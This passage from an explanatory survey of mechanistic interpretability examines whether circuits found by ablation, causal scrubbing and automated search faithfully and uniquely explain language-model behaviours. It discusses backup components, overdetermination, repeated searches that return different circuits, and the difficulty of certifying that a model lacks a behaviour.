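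Drori's critique is limited by its small models and by its use of zero ablation in most experiments, where Gao's team had used mean ablation. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have required about 100 units for choosing a pronoun. Drori disputes only the method of extracting circuits from sparse models, not the value of training them.

No full rebuttal seems to have appeared. One commenter, who mentions "our experiments" and may belong to Gao's team, was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. But they praised the evidence that units behave differently after pruning.

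Cross-layer transcoders can have the same weakness as pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines these small networks, which are trained to stand in for a model's MLPs and make its computation easier to trace. In a toy model with a known circuit, the transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step connections. If the true route runs from A through B to C, the explanation might connect A directly to C. It would predict the model's normal output correctly but mispredict the result of changing B.

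### Causal scrubbing and adversarial ablation

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing components' values with their values from other inputs, which must not harm the model's behaviour. If a researcher claims that a component represents only one fact, the replacement can come from any input that shares that fact. For example, if a neuron is said to represent only the type of quotation mark, its value should be replaceable with its value from any other text with the same mark. Components outside the circuit must also be replaceable with their values from other inputs.

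Gao and colleagues met the first demand on some tasks but not others, and found the second much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. An average contains little information about any one answer, but a value from another input may contain a specific wrong answer, which the model must ignore for the circuit to pass. The full method also tests each path through the network separately, which is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

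A commenter on Drori's post proposed another approach, adversarial ablation. The researcher chooses which components to keep, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a switch for each of the others, ablating or restoring it, to make the loss as high as possible. The switch settings must be the same for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise the procedure could exploit random noise on each prompt and make even a faithful circuit fail.

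The commenter worried that components excluded from the circuit could matter but cancel each other out. Suppose one of them adds 2 to the margin and another subtracts 2. Ablating both leaves the margin unchanged, so the circuit seems sufficient. An opponent that restores only the second lowers the margin by 2, which shows that the excluded components do matter.

These tests detect different kinds of backup. Take the earlier model, in which component a copies the name and d turns off backup b. Now add a second model with two routes, p and q, that are always active:

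margin = 3 × (p + q), with the sum limited to between −1 and 1

Both routes normally have a value of 1, so the margin is 3 with either or both of them. Suppose that in causal scrubbing, half of the substitute values come from prompts with the other answer, which makes a or q equal to −1, while d is 1 on every prompt. The opponent in adversarial ablation can set each excluded component to zero or restore it. The margins are then:

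| Reported circuit | Everything else set to zero | Causal scrubbing (average) | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup b | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Route p | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Components a and d | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both stricter tests can detect when a researcher has mistaken the backup for the main mechanism. Causal scrubbing leaves the "done" signal on. In the other test, the opponent restores that signal without restoring the component that copies the name.

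Only causal scrubbing detects the second active route. When q comes from a prompt with the other answer, it cancels p, which shows that the model's output depends on both. The opponent cannot do damage here, because restoring q adds support for the right answer.

Neither test detects the backup in the last row, which stays off as long as a and d are working. The reported circuit describes what the intact model does, but a reader relying on it would wrongly expect the behaviour to end if a and d were removed. Finding this backup requires removing them from the full model too, as Wang and colleagues' completeness test does.

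### Statistical tests of a circuit

All of these methods still need a standard for how large a difference counts as failure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents formal tests for three properties. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal.

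A hypothesis test calculates how surprising the data would be if a precise claim were true. For example, a researcher might test the claim that a circuit is no more important than a random set of the same number of components. If deleting the circuit does more damage than deleting any of 999 random sets, the chance of a result this extreme under that claim is 1 in 1,000, so the researcher can reject the claim.

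A test like this could detect a complete backup, because deleting the circuit would then do little harm, but it might miss a partial one. The IOI model loses only 11% of its margin without the three name movers, but that could still be more than it loses without most random sets of three heads. More prompts would make the 11% estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much the backups had restored.

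## Whether a behaviour has a single circuit

Researchers use faithfulness, completeness and causal scrubbing to evaluate one proposed circuit at a time, so two different circuits for the same behaviour could both pass. But they tend to write about "the IOI circuit", as if each behaviour had exactly one. Backups are one reason to doubt this, and another is that automated searches often return a different circuit each time.

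### Two causes that would each have been enough

Ablation experiments rest on the counterfactual theory of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this theory to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. In Lewis's version, an event E depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not happen without C.

The theory has trouble with overdetermination. If two fires reach a house at the same moment and either alone would have destroyed it, the house would still have burned down if one of them had been absent. The simple test therefore counts neither fire as a cause. Mueller argues that interpretability methods systematically miss causes of this kind for the same reason. The clearest case in a network is a pair of active routes that can each produce the full margin alone.

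Lewis had an answer for a slightly different case, in which the backup stays off until the primary component fails. He counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences links the two. Suppose a researcher lets a name mover and its backup both run as normal, then deletes only what the name mover wrote to the residual stream. The backup has already run and can't respond, so the margin falls. The answer therefore depends on the name mover's term in the sum, and that term depends on the name mover, which completes the chain. Measuring a head's direct effect amounts to the same thing. The two active routes have no such intermediate step, because each is still sufficient at every stage.

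But chains can also include too much. In an example that Mueller repeats, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. Mueller expects most dependences in neural networks to be non-transitive in this way, so researchers have to decide whether a circuit should include components that affect a later component but not the answer.

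Mueller examined a published circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but no earlier features feeding into it. Mueller searched for what activated this feature, rather than what changed the model's answer, and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Mueller recommends including at least some of these earlier features when the aim is to predict how a model will generalise, and leaving them out when the aim is only to edit or prune the model.

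Some cases of overdetermination disappear if researchers measure the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers instead of counting right answers. If two routes each contribute 3 to a total margin of 6, deleting one leaves the model's choice unchanged but halves the margin.

### Repeated searches that return different circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits that perform a simple copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They used ACDC, an automated method that discards each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. They ran three searches for each of the five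 conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

In the largest model, 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition, compared with 68% to 73% in the smallest model. Yet the circuits were interchangeable, in that each was 99% to 102% as accurate on prompts from another search in the same condition as on prompts from its own search.

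These differences are easy to miss because many studies use "source-level" tests, which restore every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit. If ACDC kept one of a head's 50 outgoing connections, a source-level test would restore the other 49 too, while an "edge-level" test would restore only the one ACDC kept. The team compared the two tests on the "universal core", the connections that all five conditions had in common. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. Source-level testing can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, but it doesn't always raise the score. The IOI circuit scored lower when researchers ablated whole heads than when they ablated connections.

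Circuits with different connections might still work differently. To check, the team added the connections specific to one frequency band to the universal core and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

A value of 1 means the connections help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only their own band. The value ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points. The same number of random connections added only 1 point.

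It is unclear which connections this test added. The paper defines them as the ones found in a single condition, but in every model the gain on the band's own prompts matches the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit. The paper also reports that connections found in a single condition contribute almost nothing. The test may therefore have added everything in a band's circuit outside the core. If so, it shows that complete circuits transfer between bands, which still supports the main conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of connections found in a single condition.

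Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but in four of the five models those found on more common words transferred better.

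Failing to find different mechanisms means little unless the method can detect them. The team therefore trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying needed the later attention heads and the table needed the later MLPs. The same search and transfer test clearly separated the two mechanisms, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06.

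Bayat Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why the circuits vary: the search may be noisy, several small circuits may reproduce the behaviour equally well, or the model may contain several independent routes. They consider the first two established and the third only possible. Their deletion results are evidence against fully separate routes, because such a route would have kept working after a circuit's connections were deleted. Instead, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six.

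The circuits probably share some parts that the behaviour needs. Suppose component A detects the repetition and sends that information to B and C, either of which can copy the word. A search might return A and B one time and A and C the next. Each circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, and deleting either one stops the behaviour because both contain A.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for one task, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast that many must have nearly the same output. For example, forty connections form about 1.1 trillion subsets. If each subset's total effect on the margin lies between −20 and 20, dividing that range into steps of 0.001 gives 40,000 steps, with an average of 27 million subsets in each. A difference of 0.001 won't change a decision that the model makes by a clear margin.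 But many of these subsets match only by coincidence, so a matching output is weak evidence that the model uses a particular one.

### Many ways to change the same answer

The same doubt applies to demonstrations that a group of neurons controls an answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how many neurons such a change needs, using similar riddles, three smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is.

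Changing the *Lion King* answer took as few as four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Among the riddles whose answers the full group of neurons changed, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. This was more common when the model's confidence was lower, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory.

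Intervening on any of these subsets can disturb the answer, so a successful intervention on one group doesn't make that group special. This doesn't establish that the network has different routes for producing the answer.

### Consistency and specificity

If a circuit explains a task, one would expect most of it to reappear from prompt to prompt and to differ from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components by estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the components that made this list for at least half of the prompts. They then calculated:

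reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

For example, suppose a model normally answers 80% of addition problems correctly. Its accuracy falls to 70% without a random set of components, 30% without the addition circuit, and an average of 32% without the circuits for other tasks. The necessity is high, at 0.5, but the specificity gap is only 2 percentage points, so the model needs the other circuits for addition nearly as much as it needs the addition circuit.

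The real results were much like this when the components were whole heads and MLPs, and very different when they were single neurons. Li and Subramani used two fast scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both related to attribution patching:

| Measure | Heads and MLPs: EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
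| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks. The exceptions included IOI, where deleting the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Those neurons may have had backups, or IOI may just rely mainly on attention heads.

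The low specificity arises partly because a whole MLP contributes to many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Excluding the components that two tasks shared didn't solve the problem, because deleting the rest of a task's circuit usually damaged other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was an exception. Deleting the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

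Comparing a circuit with random components can't reveal a lack of specificity. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model whose deletion reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while deleting random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so they probably carried no information about any particular city.

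Circuits differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Both methods also score components in the intact model, so they could miss the same backups.

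Some evidence suggests that a circuit can stay largely the same when the prompt format changes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added sentences to IOI prompts so that both names occurred at least twice. A procedure that discards the repeated name should fail on these prompts, but GPT-2 small still usually chose correctly. New searches on two such formats found circuits that reused every head of the original and shared 92% and 85% of its connections.

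However, the original circuit did too well on these prompts. On the harder format, its margin was 3.17, compared with 1.23 for the full model. Ablating everything outside the circuit had left the duplicate-token heads with information about only one name, which was always the wrong answer. The ablation therefore identified the wrong name for the circuit, whereas the full model had to compute which name was wrong.

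These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different units. Different searches tend to find the same attention heads, but the same connections recur less often, and the same single neurons least often. It is therefore easiest to defend the claim that a behaviour has one circuit when the circuit is made of large components, although these reveal the least about how the model does that particular task.

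### The circuit that kept all 144 heads

Before building the three-edge quote circuit, Somani tried to find exact circuits in the same GPT-2-scale model for closing quotation marks and for choosing between square and curly brackets. An exact circuit had to make the right choice on every prompt. Somani selected each circuit on a development set of prompts and tested it once on a fresh set. When a circuit failed, Somani added its test prompts to the development set for the next attempt.

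| Attempt | Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quotation marks right | Brackets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In attempt A, the bracket circuit was right on every development prompt but wrong on nine new ones. It did not pass until attempt C, when it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads, so it could not help a researcher decide which heads matter. The quote circuit in attempt C had 17 connections.

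Both tasks require detecting the type of an opening symbol and producing the matching one. Somani therefore argues that the contrast comes from how the model distributes the two behaviours rather than from a difference in difficulty, which means that a simple behaviour needn't have a small circuit.

The contrast is real but depends on how strict the standard is. By attempt B the bracket circuit was wrong on one prompt in 256, which most circuit researchers would consider excellent. In attempt C the much smaller quote circuit was also wrong on one prompt, so it failed Somani's test while the 144-head circuit passed. Even a perfect score on 512 fresh prompts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%.

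Somani also changed the selection rule for attempt C, ranking circuits first by largest worst-case margin and then by size, so a smaller exact bracket circuit may exist. But the same rule yielded a circuit with 17 connections for quotation marks, so it can't fully explain the bracket circuit's size.

### Whether backups belong in a circuit

One view is that a circuit need only describe what the intact model does, because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use and a list of every component that could perform a behaviour might include almost the whole model. The difficulty is that backups can also be active in an intact model. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, contribute to the output even when nothing has been ablated.

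Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires a circuit to include its backups, because omitting them leads to wrong predictions about what happens after a deletion. Conditional co-ablation helps researchers find these backup heads, but it has no obvious stopping point, since backups can have backups. As researchers delete more components, the damaged network also becomes less like the original network they set out to explain.

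The results on repeated searches suggest a third answer, that a behaviour should be described by a set of equivalent circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. In models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuits. But a majority vote can discard a backup that few searches select, so it only partly describes the set.

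Finding a set of equivalent circuits also requires a definition of "equivalent". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for any two models with the same outputs, there is a third, more detailed model whose circuit can be simplified into either of theirs. If sharing a more detailed version were enough to make circuits equivalent, any two circuits with the same behaviour would count as the same explanation. The paper concludes that comparisons need a fixed level of detail, and that one circuit will have different interpretations at different levels.

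Which view is best depends on what the circuit is for. In the example where A passes information to both B and C, knowing about A and B is enough to predict the model's answers on ordinary inputs, provided that C would give the same answers. Leaving out a backup causes wrong predictions only on inputs where the routes disagree or the listed one fails.

To remove the behaviour, a researcher must break every route, either by deleting A or by deleting both B and C. A researcher who knows only about A and B might delete B and leave the behaviour intact. Somani's model, for example, still closed nearly all the quotations correctly without the two heads selected for the task.

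Knowing the set of equivalent circuits helps here, because the parts they share are the most efficient to delete. But Li and Subramani's results suggest that widely shared components also support other tasks, so deleting A may badly damage those tasks. Deleting B and C instead may be safer, but an undiscovered third route could then preserve the behaviour on its own.

Certifying that a model can't perform a behaviour is harder still, because the claim covers every component and every input in question, including routes nobody has found. A faithful circuit doesn't help, since running it alone shows only that one route works. Average accuracy isn't enough either, because one success in 256 would refute the certificate, even though one error in 256 hardly matters for a circuit meant to explain how a model chooses a bracket.
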